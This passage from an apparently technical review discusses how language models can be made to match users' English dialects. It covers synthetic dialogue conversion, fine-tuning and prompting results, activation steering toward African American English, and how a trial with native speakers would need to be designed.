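- **Conversion.** A model changes the words and spellings, then applies the grammar rules one at a time. Given all the rules at once, even strong models slid back into American grammar.
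- **Correction.** The software reverses doubtful changes and adds ones that the model missed. For example, models tended to give Australians *aubergine*, although Australians say *eggplant*.

The method produces three versions of each dialogue. The first has only local words and spelling, the second has the grammar that users use, and the third has the smaller set of grammar rules that linguists approved for assistants. A developer could take the user's turns from the second version and the assistant's turns from the third. Native speakers preferred the third version to the second as an assistant's reply in about 81 percent of pairs.

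They did not compare it with the version that changes only words and spelling, so they may have picked the milder of two options they disliked. In one Australian example, even the assistant's version begins "That there sounds like an exciting adventure!"

Fine-tuning on this data raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy at picking the right reply from a list from about 30 percent to about 90 percent. Its accuracy at naming the variety used in real texts from the International Corpus of English rose from 38.9 to 58.3 percent. Both tests measure recognition, so the results don't show that the model would write a good reply. Oh and colleagues used them instead of open-ended writing because they found language models unreliable as judges of dialect. The nine varieties don't include AAE.

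### Prompts, settings and steering

A simple instruction may produce as much dialect as retraining does. When the prompt named the variety, OLMo-2-7B used AAE features at 57 percent of the rate in real tweets. The calibrated version of OLMo-2-1B reached 17 percent of its users' rate without such a prompt. The models and baselines differ, but these results don't suggest that retraining produces more AAE than prompting.

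The wording of the instruction affects how closely a model matches the user. When Kou and colleagues also told OLMo-2-7B that it was an assistant from the user's community, its convergence rose from 0.058 to 0.136 for British spelling, but only from 0.001 to 0.008 for AAE. Giving the assistant an identity therefore does little for AAE speakers, and it risks introducing stereotypes about that identity.

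A setting can add the right instruction to the prompt for users who choose it. Everyone else's replies stay the same, and users who turn the setting off get fully standard English again, which the retrained model could not produce on request. But the setting doesn't help people who never find it.

Instructions also work less reliably on small models. Marquardt and Brule (2025), in *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice*, found that fine-tuning on as few as 100 examples made Llama 3.2 1B more conversational than a system prompt did. However, they studied tone rather than dialect, and a style that suits every user is much easier to teach than one that has to vary between users.

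Another option is to change the model's internal activations while it writes. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* describes how to do this with 7,000 tweets in AAE and standard English. The researchers averaged the difference in activations between the two versions to get a direction from standard English toward AAE. They added a small step in that direction at the four layers that seemed to affect dialect most. This shifted six models toward AAE continuations of AAE tweets about twice as much as the best of the alternatives, which included prompting and light fine-tuning.

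*Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?* (2026) uses the same kind of calculation to move models from Modern Standard Arabic toward a regional dialect, also without retraining. In principle, a developer could adjust the size of the step for each user. But the AAE study measured which continuation of a tweet a model prefers, which is quite different from giving advice. Only developers with access to the model's internals can use this method, whereas anyone can write a prompt.

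Collecting good dialect text and having speakers check the results would be a much bigger obstacle to retraining than computing. The repeated DPO runs on OLMo-2-1B took only about 185 hours of GPU time in total.

### What a trial with speakers would have to measure

Kou and colleagues had no outside participants, so they don't know whether AAE or Singlish speakers like the calibrated replies. Software wrote the dialect in every request in these experiments, so a trial would need speakers to send their own messages. Each speaker could then compare replies that give the same advice with different amounts of dialect, without knowing which method produced each one. They could say which reply they would want and whether any sounded mocking.

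The amounts of dialect should range from none to more than the speaker uses. The calibrated pairs are based on the assumption that the user's own density of dialect features is the right target, but research on accommodation suggests that people prefer convergence that stops short of a full match. If AAE speakers preferred replies with a fifth of their own density, the AAE result that was counted as a failure would be about right.

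The average rate of dialect would not be enough to show whether individual replies match the user. If nine replies in ten contain no dialect and the tenth has ten times the user's rate, the average equals the user's rate, but none of the replies match it. The trial should therefore also count the replies that go well past the user's rate, and check whether the model uses more dialect after the same person writes more of it.

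The model needs to be tested on far more than 300 requests from standard English users, because there are so many of them. Kou and colleagues estimate that about 0.12 percent of opening English messages in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, contain one of the AAE features they checked, or about 1,200 messages per million conversations. The calibrated model used 0.001 extra dialect features per 100 words with standard users, but the rate could plausibly have been as high as 0.013. With one 300-word reply per conversation, a million conversations would contain roughly 3,000 stray features at the lower rate or 39,000 at the higher one, both more than the 1,200 messages the training was meant to serve. The test should also include learners of English, because their mistakes can look like dialect features.

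Language models can't yet replace a dialect's speakers as judges. In the DiaLLM study, a model compared replies from two models trained with GRPO, one aimed at Australian English and one whose reward counted dialect features of any variety. It rated the first model's replies as more Australian every time, but the Australian judges agreed with it only 34 percent of the time. To detect a 60 to 40 preference between two replies, the trial would need about 200 people judging one pair each, for each variety and each kind of request. It would also need several training runs of each method, because one of the four one-sided runs had three times the effect of the others.
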